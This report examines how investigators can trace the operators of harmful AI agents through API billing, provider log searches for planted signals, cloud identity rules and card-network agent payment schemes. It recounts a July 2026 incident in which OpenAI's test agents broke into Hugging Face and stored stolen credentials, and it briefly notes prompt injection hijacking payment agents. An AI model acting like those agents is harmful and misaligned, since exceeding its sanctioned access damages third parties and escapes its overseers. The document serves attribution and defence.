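Expiry dates limit the damage from old leaks. Microsoft advises customers to replace their keys regularly, or to sign in through its identity service, which issues temporary credentials. The family that owns the tire shop created its key in 2021 to show Google Maps on its website. In December 2025 the family turned on Gemini for a small internal app, which silently gave the old key access to Gemini too. The security firm Truffle Security disclosed the problem in February 2026. According to *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, Google first called it "intended behavior", later accepted that it was a bug, and scheduled a fix for 19 June, nine days after the family's loss.

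An expiry date alone might not have protected the shop, since a replacement Maps key would have been just as public. Restricting the key to Maps would have worked. A 90-day expiry would not have helped the Mexican developers much either, because the thief needed only two days.

### Who bears the loss

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. People whose API keys are stolen have no comparable protection and depend on their contract or the provider's goodwill. Microsoft's customer agreement makes the customer responsible for any use of its products that breaks the agreement, although a lawyer might dispute whether that includes use by a thief. The Mexican developers asked Google for relief, but by early March 2026 it had not offered to adjust the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026).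 The Brazilian poster complained that the billing delay at first kept Google's support staff from seeing the charges, which left the family to prove what had happened.

Providers have some grounds for resisting refunds. Customers decide where to keep their keys, and they might be less careful if they expected a refund. A dishonest customer could also run up a large bill and blame a thief. But the provider sets the defaults, sees the requests as they arrive and can stop them. Refunding an $82,000 bill also probably costs the provider much less than $82,000, because its list prices include a margin. It would be reasonable for customers to pay up to a limit they had chosen, and for the provider to absorb any charges it allowed above that limit, unless it could show that the customer was lying.

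That rule would also give providers more reason to look for the thief. At present, a provider that collects the full bill from the victim has been paid for the thief's usage, so an investigation would only add to its costs.

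## The Hugging Face intrusion and a way to match an act to an account

Using a stolen API key still produces a bill, though it names the key's owner rather than the thief. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents itself, in an internal test of its models' hacking skills, so there was no customer's bill to follow. Hugging Face reconstructed thousands of the agents' actions but could not tell whose agents they were until the two companies compared their findings a week later.

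### How the two companies made the match

Hugging Face dates the last of about 17,600 recovered actions to 13 July, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had shut the intruder out and reported the case to law enforcement. It still did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether a model provider was serving it or the attacker was running an open-weight model, so it could not know whether any provider had logs worth requesting.

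OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged agents in OpenAI's own network, but nothing yet suggested a connection to the break-in. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and told Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI realized it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

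OpenAI found the credentials through its logs, but it needed Hugging Face's records to show that they came from the same incident. Luck also helped, because the alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI that had played no part in the break-in. Without that alert, the match might have taken much longer. Billing records at other companies would have helped little, because the agents had used the accounts of strangers whose credentials had leaked.

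The cut-off came a week before OpenAI was named, and no court has issued a judgment. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent, and that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the US computer crime law.

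### Planting a signal and searching for it

Chocron and colleagues use the case to illustrate the problem their method is meant to solve. Under the method, the victim complains to an authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The investigator plants a distinctive signal where the agent will read it, then asks model providers to search for that signal in their logs from the few minutes when the agent read it.

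An exact-text signal is a string of characters that the provider can find by ordinary text search. An investigator tracing the agent behind the fake phone shop could write to the shop as a customer and quote an invented reference such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent has to pass the message to its model to answer it, so the reference appears in the provider's log next to an account. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion codes, so the same code is very unlikely to appear in another account's log by chance.

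Ordinary software can accidentally garble or drop such a string. A telephone agent that turns speech into text may mishear it, and a browsing agent that summarizes a page may leave it out. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues propose meaning-based signals, which are properties of the content, such as its topic, tone, purpose or layout, rather than its exact words. A customer's anger, for example, should still come through in a transcript or summary. The provider detects the signal with a classifier, a program trained to recognize that property.

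Many customers are angry, so one such signal identifies nobody. The investigator therefore plants several and looks for the combination, in four steps.

1. The investigator draws up a list of possible signals that suit the situation, picks *k* of them at random, keeps the choice secret and works them into what the agent will read.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read the material and sends each provider the *k* signals, a short period to search and a threshold, *m*.
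3. The provider counts how many of the *k* signals appear in each session that was active in that period. A session is one conversation or one attempt at a task. It counts as a match if it contains at least *m* of them.
4. The provider ranks the matching sessions and looks into the accounts behind them. It can warn or suspend a customer itself, or give the result to the investigator.

If *k* is five and *m* is four, a session can lose one signal and still match. There are 142,506 ways to choose five signals from a list of 30.

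The signals have to be fairly common, because a very rare one would stand out to anyone reading the message. But a signal that appears in most sessions would hardly narrow the search. Chocron and colleagues checked 500 ordinary examples for each candidate signal and kept the signals whose frequency was in the middle of the range.

Timing is easy when the agent answers messages, because the investigator knows when they sent each message. An agent that chooses its own targets is harder to reach. The investigator has to guess where it will go next, perhaps to the next server in a sequence, and leave the signal there in a file that sends an alert when opened. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search will find nothing.

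Planting a signal may not always be necessary, because Chocron and colleagues' definition of an exact-text signal also covers any long passage the agent has read that is unique within the period searched. Hugging Face might have sent providers a distinctive error message that its servers had returned to the intruder, and the time they returned it. OpenAI would have found the message only if it had searched the logs of its own tests as well as its customers' accounts.

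### Tests on chats, web pages and hacking puzzles

Chocron and colleagues tested the method in three settings. They applied a small classifier to the model's internal activity for the conversations, and a small language model to the text for the other two settings.

| Setting | Marked material | Unmarked material |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Synthetic twelve-turn chats on everyday subjects, with some of the user's turns rewritten to carry the signals | About 180,000 synthetic chats |
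| Web pages | Pages drawn from 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | About 200,000 pages from the same archive |
| Hacking | An agent's attempts at 15 purpose-built puzzles, on pages rewritten to carry the signals | 300 attempts, half to set the classifier's thresholds and half to test it |

Exact-text search worked almost perfectly when nobody altered the text. It recovered every code the researchers put into a conversation or a puzzle server's response. On web pages, the difficulty was getting the string to the model. When another model first extracted the page's content, the visible strings the researchers report still arrived more than 60 percent of the time.

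The meaning-based results depend heavily on the threshold. The last column of this table multiplies each measured false-match rate by a million sessions.

| Setting | Signals required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched | False matches per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | 106,000 |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% | 20,000 |
| Web pages | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% | 2,300 |
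| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| Conversations | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% | 2,000 |
| Hacking | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 36,000 |
| Hacking | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% | 18,000 |

The hacking figures are the least certain. The 96.4 percent appears to be 27 of 28 attempts, and the false-match rates come from 150 unmarked attempts. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones. This gave the classifier more text to find a signal in and may have raised the detection rates. None of the tests used a provider's real logs, where sessions vary much more than synthetic chats about everyday subjects.

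An operator can avoid some matches by deliberately rewriting or discarding what the agent reads, but in these tests doing so also tended to remove information the agent needed.

### Why the threshold matters among a million sessions

Suppose a provider has one million sessions in the period searched, and the investigator has planted nine signals. Each signal appears by chance in 10 percent of unrelated sessions, independently of the others. The chance that an unrelated session contains exactly *j* of the nine is

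C(9, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(9 − *j*),

where C(9, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* signals from nine. For five signals this is 126 × 0.00001 × 0.6561, or about 0.00083, which gives 827 sessions in a million. Adding the sessions that contain six, seven, eight or nine brings the total to about 890.

Raising the threshold quickly removes false matches but makes the right session easier to miss. The last column below assumes the classifier has a 90 percent chance of detecting each planted signal in the agent's own session.

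| Signals required, out of nine | Expected false matches | Chance of finding the right session |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 890 | 99.9% |
| 6 | About 64 | 99.2% |
| 7 | About 3 | 94.7% |
| 8 | About 0.08 | 77.5% |

Seven looks like the best choice here, because a reviewer could look at four sessions in a morning and would miss the right one about one time in twenty.

Real signals tend to occur together. For example, an angry customer is more likely to write in short sentences and to mention a refund. In the hacking tests, an unmarked session set off an average of 6.3 of the classifier's 28 signals, or 22.5 percent. If the signals were independent, about 0.8 percent of unmarked sessions would contain at least five of a chosen seven. Chocron and colleagues measured 3.8 percent, nearly five times as many, although on only 150 sessions.

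Searching a shorter period reduces the number of candidates. If only 20,000 sessions were active in the two minutes around the investigator's message, the six-of-nine rule for conversations would produce about 40 false matches instead of 2,000. The investigator could also write again an hour later with newly drawn signals and keep only the accounts that matched both times. In a conversation, the provider could also compare each candidate's logged answers from the model with the reply the investigator received, which would probably eliminate most of the remaining false matches.

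Without such checks, a meaning-based match is only a lead. A provider might reasonably respond to one by reading a session or asking a customer a question, but it should have more evidence before closing a business's account or giving a name to the police.

### Getting providers to search

Chocron and colleagues assume that providers process authorised requests honestly and do not warn the customer. A provider has no general duty to run such a search for a platform or a security company, and a foreign provider may also ignore the police. The victim seldom knows which provider to ask, so the investigator has to send the request to all the likely ones. When an operator switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, the signal may reach one company while another has the log of the attack.

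A provider may also be investigating itself. OpenAI announced its role within a day of making the match, but a company that expected a large lawsuit might search more slowly or less thoroughly. An outside auditor could plant test signals through its own account and check whether the provider finds them. This would detect a broken search system, but it might not detect a provider that made an exception for one embarrassing case.

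The logs must also still exist. A week passed between the last recovered action at Hugging Face and the match, and a private victim may take much longer to find someone willing to make a request. Chocron and colleagues suggest keeping the data for meaning-based searches in a short-lived cache. Once the cache expires, the provider can search only the text it has kept. Some providers agree not to store certain business customers' prompts, so a later search of those accounts would find nothing. Keeping everything for a year would help investigators, but it would also expose a year of everybody's prompts to hackers and litigants.

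### Searching other people's conversations

The search takes place inside the provider, so the investigator sees no unrelated sessions. This protects users better than handing over the logs would. But the provider's software still has to examine every session in the period, including those of people who have nothing to do with the case.

Exact-text search intrudes little because it checks only whether a session contains a string such as RMA-7T4Q19. Meaning-based search requires the provider to sort its customers' sessions by properties such as mood and subject. The signals Chocron and colleagues used for web pages included religious, medical and gambling content. A false match could lead an employee to read a stranger's questions about an illness or a divorce. At 2,000 false matches per million, the loss of privacy could easily outweigh the benefit of tracing one fraudulent phone shop, unless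 the provider first used software to narrow the list.

The more serious danger is a dishonest request. A government trying to find who leaked a memo could send providers a sentence from it and ask which accounts had pasted that sentence into a chatbot. The request would look much like a legitimate search for text that an agent had read. A company could try the same thing to identify an employee who had used a model to help write a complaint.

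Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept requests only from authenticated parties with a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests, keep a record for auditors, and put matches through abuse or legal review before acting on them. These rules would stop a casual snoop but would do less against an official with genuine credentials who lies about the reason for a request.

A further safeguard would require investigators to deposit their signals with a court or an independent body before planting them. The provider could then confirm that the text was new and that an investigator had written it to be found. This rule would prevent the search for the leaked memo, but it would also rule out searches for text an agent had already read, such as Hugging Face's error message. Those searches could require a judge's approval instead.

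Courts have begun to deal with a similar problem with search engines. After a fatal arson in Denver in 2020, the police obtained a warrant for Google accounts that had searched for the address of the house. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether such a warrant was valid without grounds to suspect any particular person. A warrant based on a planted signal is easier to defend than one based on an address, which neighbours and delivery drivers might look up innocently, because only somebody who received the planted message should have its text.

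### When a match does not lead to the operator

A correct match identifies an account. The provider's billing record may then identify the operator, unless the account belongs to a reseller or to someone whose key the operator stole. A reseller that kept its own logs could repeat the search and find which of its customers sent the text, but few are likely to welcome the request.

An account may also run many agents that pass work to one another. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) tested how well an investigator could identify which agent in such a group was responsible for a failure. It used an F1 score, which falls when the investigator misses a responsible agent or blames an innocent one. The score averaged 29.7 percent with the ordinary records of three systems for connecting agents. It rose to 95.5 percent with added records of who had assigned each task, which agent received it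 and what followed. The score was zero for one system's ordinary records because they lacked the links needed to identify the responsible agent.

When the agents belong to different companies, a search may correctly find the account behind an agent that only summarised the planted message, while another company's agent did the harm.

A search that finds nothing is poor evidence that any particular customer is innocent. The operator may be running an open-weight model on their own machine, the agent may never have read the signal, the log may have expired, or the investigator may have asked the wrong companies.

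## Identity rules for companies that rent out computing power

A model provider's logs don't help identify the operator of an agent that runs on a downloaded open-weight model. If the operator runs the model on a rented server, however, the server company still bills a customer. American law does not generally require the company to find out who that customer is. The Commerce Department proposed such a requirement in January 2024, but it was apparently still only a proposal in December 2026.

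### What the Commerce Department proposed

President Trump ordered the identity rule on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, in Executive Order 13984. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking American targets from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended the plan to foreign resellers and added reports on AI training, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

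The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. It includes free trials and virtual private servers, which are slices of a shared machine that often cost a few dollars a month. It probably leaves out model providers, because someone who buys access to Claude generally uses a model that Anthropic has installed, so the identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI would remain voluntary.

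A provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment, and the network addresses from which they use the account. For a company, it would also collect details of anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it or has substantial control over it. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identity numbers because they would be too burdensome to check. The provider would then verify foreign customers and foreign owners, using documents or other methods, until it reasonably believed it knew who they were, as banks must. It would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account, which is less time than banks must keep theirs.

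A foreign reseller of American server time would have to run the same checks. If it didn't, its American supplier would have 30 days to stop selling to it.

Providers would not have to verify the identities of American customers, because the 2021 order concerned foreign threats. The rule would also exclude foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies and companies that only register web addresses. Any provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it already followed good practices against abuse.

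Providers would separately have to tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with hacking, and identify the customer. The bureau planned to set the exact threshold later. Biden's order had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 calculations.

### Objections from hosting companies

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents cloud providers, web hosts and domain registrars, asked Commerce to withdraw the rule. It argued that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign until it checks them. Since mistakes could bring large fines, a cautious provider would verify every customer, including Americans.

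The coalition also feared that the definition was broad enough to cover blogging sites and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's network address. Others wanted a broad definition. The Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade body, had argued that it should include web hosting and domain registration.

Commerce estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a survey in which banks took 31 to 210 days and spent $500 to $4,500 on each review. Those figures probably come largely from reviews of corporate clients, so they are a poor guide to checking someone who wants a $10-a-month server. But even Commerce's $39 is almost four months' rent for that customer, and a small host might reasonably decide to stop serving foreigners.

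The coalition quoted a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded in 2023 that the checks were "unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers and might annoy allies. Neither group is neutral, because the coalition's members would have to pay for the checks and the committee included executives from telecommunications and technology companies. But nobody seems to have measured how many attacks such checks would prevent.

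### What has happened since

AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the instruction to collect training reports, but Trump's own 2021 order stayed in place. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was due to repeat his call on 8 December 2026 for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour. Smith's reasons include the spread of open-weight models, which people often run on rented machines. Microsoft could also absorb the cost of such checks more easily than a small competitor.

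Other proposals focus on very large customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggested that the US government require providers to check customers who use more than a threshold amount of computing power. The government would set the threshold to cover developers of the most advanced models and almost no one else, and would adjust it as technology changed. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers.

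Recent export controls go further for Chinese customers. A rule published in January 2026 allows some exports of advanced chips to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous" identity checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). Since 19 November, another rule has required exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other places on an American list, or to those companies' subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A data centre that wants such chips therefore has to know who its customers' parent companies are.

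The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, is milder. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

India already has a broader rule than any of these. In 2022 its computer emergency agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres, cloud companies and sellers of virtual private servers and VPNs to record customers' validated names and addresses and their reason for buying the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. Several VPN companies moved their servers out of India instead of complying.

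### An agent on a small rented server

Suppose the operator of the fake phone shop rents one virtual private server for $10 a month. The agent's program runs there and sends requests to a model hosted elsewhere. The table shows which of these schemes would require someone to check the operator's identity.

| Scheme | Customers it covers | Would it cover the phone shop's operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, identity checks | Foreign customers of American providers, however small | Yes, if the operator is foreign and the provider American |
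| Commerce proposal, training reports | Foreign customers training very large models | No |
| Egan and Heim | Customers above a high computing threshold | No |
| November 2026 chip rule | Chinese and certain other companies using large amounts of computing power | No |
| India's 2022 order | All customers, however small | Yes, if the provider must follow Indian law |

The operator falls far below the thresholds. The November rule starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American export controls use to rate chips. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The training reports don't apply to the phone shop's agent, because it isn't training anything. Even if the operator rented an H100 and trained a model on it continuously, at about 10^15 calculations a second, reaching the threshold of 10^26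 calculations would take more than 3,000 years.

Those thresholds work for monitoring who builds the most powerful models. Fraud and harassment need very little computing power, so a rule that could help their victims has to cover cheap servers, and therefore millions of harmless customers too.

Commerce's identity checks would also miss many operators. American operators would only have to give details that nobody verified, and foreign operators could rent from foreign companies. The Russian speaker behind Patriot Bait, for instance, used a virtual machine in the Netherlands.

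### A model on the operator's own machine

An operator can avoid both the model bill and the server bill by running everything at home. An open-weight model is a set of files containing the numbers, called weights, that determine its answers. The operator downloads the files, and a free program loads them into a graphics card's memory. When a buyer writes to the phone shop, the program uses the card to compute a reply. No request goes to a model provider, so there is no account, API key, log or invoice.

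Model size limits this method. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs equipment that few small fraudsters would buy. They would probably rent it, which would give the server company a billing record. Smith's proposal might help in these cases if it covered people who only run a model as well as those who develop one.

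With a smaller model at home, an investigator has to look for other records.

| Record | Who holds it | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the graphics card | Shop and card issuer | Millions of gamers buy the same cards |
| Download of the model | Site that hosts the files | It may require no account, and thousands of people download the same files |
| Internet connection | Internet provider | The operator may use a VPN |
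| Web address, advertisements, phone number | Each seller | The operator may pay with a stolen card |
| Buyers' payments | Acquiring bank | The account may be in somebody else's name |
| Prompts and instructions | The operator's own computer | Police must find the computer first |

The purchase and download records are useful mainly for confirming a suspicion, because they match too many innocent people to raise one. The buyers' payments are as informative as before, so running the model at home gives the phone shop's operator little protection. It would give much more to someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, whose running costs were the only money an investigator could have followed.

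### Seven thousand requests for an anonymous company

Even where a rule requires identity checks, the people responsible may not carry them out. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this on firms that set up companies for customers. International standards required these firms to establish who was really behind each company. The researchers asked for shell companies, which have no real business of their own, and said they wanted confidentiality.

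For *Global Shell Games*, researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries, according to the FACT Coalition's summary. The emails came from 21 invented people, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Global Shell Games* (2014). In the basic version, a consultant from a small, rich country with little corruption asked how to set up a company and which documents the firm would need. Other versions changed one feature. In some, the sender worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia, which was meant to suggest terrorist financing. Others cited the international standards or the penalties for ignoring them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording rather than to the kind of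 firm.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman counted a firm as compliant if it asked for certified or notarised proof of identity. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for this, and 22 percent asked for no identity document at all.

Citing international law made no significant difference, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014). Offering to pay extra made firms less likely to comply. When the email showed signs of corruption, fewer firms replied and fewer asked for proper identification. The drop in identification requests may partly reflect caution, because some careful firms probably ignored the email instead of asking for documents.

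Firms in tax havens were more likely to comply than firms in wealthy countries such as the United States and Britain. In *Anonymous shell companies* (2017), Allred, Findley and colleagues analysed data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less often than those in developing countries. A likely reason is that rich countries had spent years pressing havens such as Jersey and the Cayman Islands to license and inspect these firms, while many American states did not ask who owned a new company.

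The researchers did not buy the companies, and some firms might have asked for documents later. The emails also date from 2011 and 2012, and many countries have since tightened their rules. But a fraudster needs only one careless firm, and an agent could write 20 emails in a minute or two. If half the firms reply and 22 percent of those ask for no documents, about 11 percent of emails succeed, and sending 20 gives a 90 percent chance of at least one offer.

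Cloud companies may be easier to supervise than these firms. Commerce estimated that its rule might affect as few as 25 providers, excluding resellers. With resellers included, its highest estimate was 1,837. Careless providers would presumably attract the customers whom others turned away.

### A company with a borrowed director

In December 2009, police in Bangkok found about 35 tonnes of North Korean weapons on a cargo plane. SP Trading, a company registered in New Zealand, had leased the plane. Its director was Lu Zhang, a young woman in Auckland who had lent her name to GT Group, a firm that set up companies for customers. Zhang was a nominee, someone who holds a position or shares on another person's behalf. Findley and colleagues' book *Global Shell Games* recounts that a court convicted her on 74 counts of giving a false address, but soon released her because she clearly knew of no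 other crime. The rest of GT Group's conduct was legal in New Zealand at the time, although the firm had also formed companies that laundered money for Mexico's Sinaloa cartel.

The phone shop's operator could rent a server in the same way, with a more careful nominee. For a few hundred dollars, a firm sets up a company and supplies a woman as its only director and shareholder. She has a genuine passport and gives her true address. In a private agreement, she promises to follow the operator's instructions and authorizes the operator to act for the company.

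The company then applies to a cloud provider that follows Commerce's proposal exactly. The provider asks who owns at least 25 percent of the company, and the company names the nominee. It asks who else has substantial control, and she says nobody does. Her face matches her passport, the public register lists the company under her name, and the company's payment card works. The provider can now form a reasonable but mistaken belief about who the customer is. The nominee has lied about control, which may well be a crime, but the private agreement is not in any register the provider could search.

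The file still gives an investigator a starting point. Police can ask the nominee which firm recruited her, and then ask that firm who paid for the company. If she and the firm are in different countries, each question may take months, and the firm may be able to provide only an email address. The payment for the company could be the best lead, because the operator may have been less careful about it than about the server.

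### Do the checks deter anyone?

A British rule change gives some evidence that identity rules deter misuse. Until June 2017, Scottish limited partnerships, a type of business that money launderers had used heavily, could keep their controllers secret. The government then began requiring them to register the controllers' names. By the end of that year, the number of new partnerships being registered had fallen about 80 percent from its 2015 peak, according to the campaign group Global Witness. Some customers probably moved to other types of company, and publicity about money laundering scandals may also have contributed to the fall, but its size suggests that many customers had wanted the secrecy.

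Evidence from American real estate is more mixed. In 2016 FinCEN began requiring title insurers to identify the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage in Manhattan and Miami. The economists Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala estimated that companies' cash purchases then fell by about 70 percent. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi later found no such effect, and suggested that the rule didn't deter buyers because the authorities did little to verify the names or enforce it. If they are right, a cloud rule that let customers enter unverified details would not deter many operators either.

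Investigations provide better evidence for keeping records than for checking passports. In the Rapper Bot case, the hosting company had no federal duty to verify its customer, but its record of a PayPal payment was enough for investigators to begin tracing the customer. Commerce's proposal would have required the company to keep those payment details and network addresses even for an American customer. This requirement would probably help most with hosts that now keep almost no records, and it could work without passport checks.

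## Card networks' identity schemes for shopping agents

Card networks are trying to attach an identity and a permission to each purchase an agent makes, whereas a cloud provider checks a customer's identity before the customer's agent has done anything. The networks designed their schemes for shopping agents, which buy things their users want, so most of the people enrolled will be honest. But the schemes are also meant to create a record that links an agent to a person or company, and the victim of a harmful agent usually has no such record.

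### What a shop and a bank normally see

The simplest way for an agent to buy something is to use a website as its user would. The user gives it a card number or lets it use a shop account with a saved card. The agent opens the site in a browser, fills the basket and completes the checkout form. The shop receives a name, a delivery address and a card number, and the issuing bank receives the card number, the amount and the shop's details, so both may have no record that an agent made the purchase.

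The agent may still look suspicious, perhaps because it finishes the checkout in four seconds from a data centre's network address. Visa's *From bot to buyer* warns that agents' purchases often match patterns older fraud systems block. The shop must then either turn away a paying customer or admit what might be a thief's program testing stolen cards. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, a shop needs to know whether the agent is recognized, whether it is acting for a specific, authenticated user, and whether that user told it to make this purchase.

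### Buying a pair of shoes under Google's protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. AP2 records the user's permission in two digitally signed records called mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

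AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample records for a pair of gold trainers costing $199. The user has allowed up to $200 and is not present for the purchase.

1. The agent turns the user's request into limits: one pair of these shoes, from this shop, for no more than $200.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved, shows the user the limits. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so another program cannot use them.
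3. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a description of it that includes the price and the returns policy.
4. The agent signs its own mandates for this basket and this payment. Both contain a hash of the shop's description, a short code that would change if anyone altered the price or the goods.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the user's digital wallet, which checks them against the limits and returns a token, a stand-in for the card number. The wallet may consult the card network first.
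6. The agent sends the token and the mandates for the goods to the shop. The shop checks the basket against the limits and asks its payment processor for the money.
7. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket. The processor and the shop then issue signed receipts.

In the sample, the agent signs for the shoes 19 seconds after the user's approval, which expires after an hour.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop an attacker from hiding instructions in what an agent reads, so they treat the agent as a possible attacker. Somebody who hijacked this agent could not make it send the $199 to a stranger, because the wallet would reject the payment. Protection against repeat purchases is weaker. The agent's software must not use the same permission twice, but the wallet, network and processor are allowed but not required to reject a second attempt.

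AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lists who may be able to produce the records in a dispute.

| Holder | What it may be able to produce | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | Both kinds of mandate and both receipts | An independent witness, if the dispute is with the agent's provider |
| Shop | Mandate and receipt for the goods | The payment mandate |
| Wallet, card network and processor | Mandate and receipt for the payment | The list of goods |

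The shared hash lets an investigator match the shop's half of the record to the wallet's half, but AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these records or how a customer can get them. If the shop deletes its half after six months, a later investigator could prove the payment and the limits on it, but perhaps not what the user had agreed to buy.

The signature may not be the user's own either. AP2 lets a company that provides agents sign for its users after they approve the purchase on the company's own screen, and the shoe example uses such a company's key. If the user later denies approving the purchase, the signature shows only that the company vouched for the approval. The alternative, a credential that an outside issuer gives the user, is better evidence because the issuer need not have a stake in the agent.

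### What Visa and Mastercard add

AP2 limits what an agent can do but does not establish whose agent it is. A mandate contains the agent's public key, but the key alone does not identify anyone, and AP2 leaves it to other systems to decide which agents to trust.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets shops check whether a shopping agent is approved. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that shops, or the companies that relay their web traffic, check signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent can also indicate whether it is browsing or buying, and send signed data that helps the shop recognize the customer and take payment.

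Mastercard's Agent Pay similarly lets the company that relays a shop's traffic admit approved agents and block untrusted visitors. According to Mastercard, an admitted agent then enters a special token in the ordinary card fields, so the shop does not have to change its checkout.

Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which resembles AP2's mandates. The FIDO Alliance describes it as one tamper-resistant record of the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. Legal Context Protocol, an unofficial summary, reports that the card issuer signs the identity part, which is valid for about a year. That signature would link the purchase to the checks the issuer made when it opened the account. The specification is still a draft, version 0.1, according to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*.

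These schemes are already in use to some extent. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have both processed real payments by agents since December 2025. GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies, argues that existing law can mostly assign responsibility for what agents do, but that proving who delegated what is harder in practice. GLEIF has an interest in this argument because it proposes its own credentials as part of the solution, but the shoe example supports the argument.

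### The promise of operator traceability

An agent that uses both Visa and Mastercard might have to pass two sets of checks. On 10 September 2026 the two networks and Ant International, a digital payments company whose Alipay+ service connects more than 50 wallets and banking apps, announced work on a shared Know Your Agent (KYA) framework. KYA schemes tie an agent's identity and permissions to a verified person or company. The companies' joint statement (Ant International, 2026) lists three elements: shared certification requirements, continuous monitoring of transactions, and "Cross-network Operator Traceability".

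The last of these would link each agent to "a validated operator, cardholder, or business / organization". The "or" matters to a victim because each kind of link could identify a different party. A link to a company that runs shopping agents for ten million customers identifies the company, which would then have to find the customer in its own records. A link to a cardholder may identify someone whose card a thief enrolled. The statement does not define "operator" or explain who would hold the link, how long they would keep it, or whether anyone outside the networks could ask for it.

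It also describes future work. The companies "will now explore opportunities to work towards common principles", and each network will keep its own process for verifying agents and approving payments. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, is at a similar stage. When it announced its draft framework, EMVCo (2026) wrote that it might consider two topics for future publications, KYA and a standard signal that an agent made a payment. Without that signal, an issuing bank may not know that an agent was involved.

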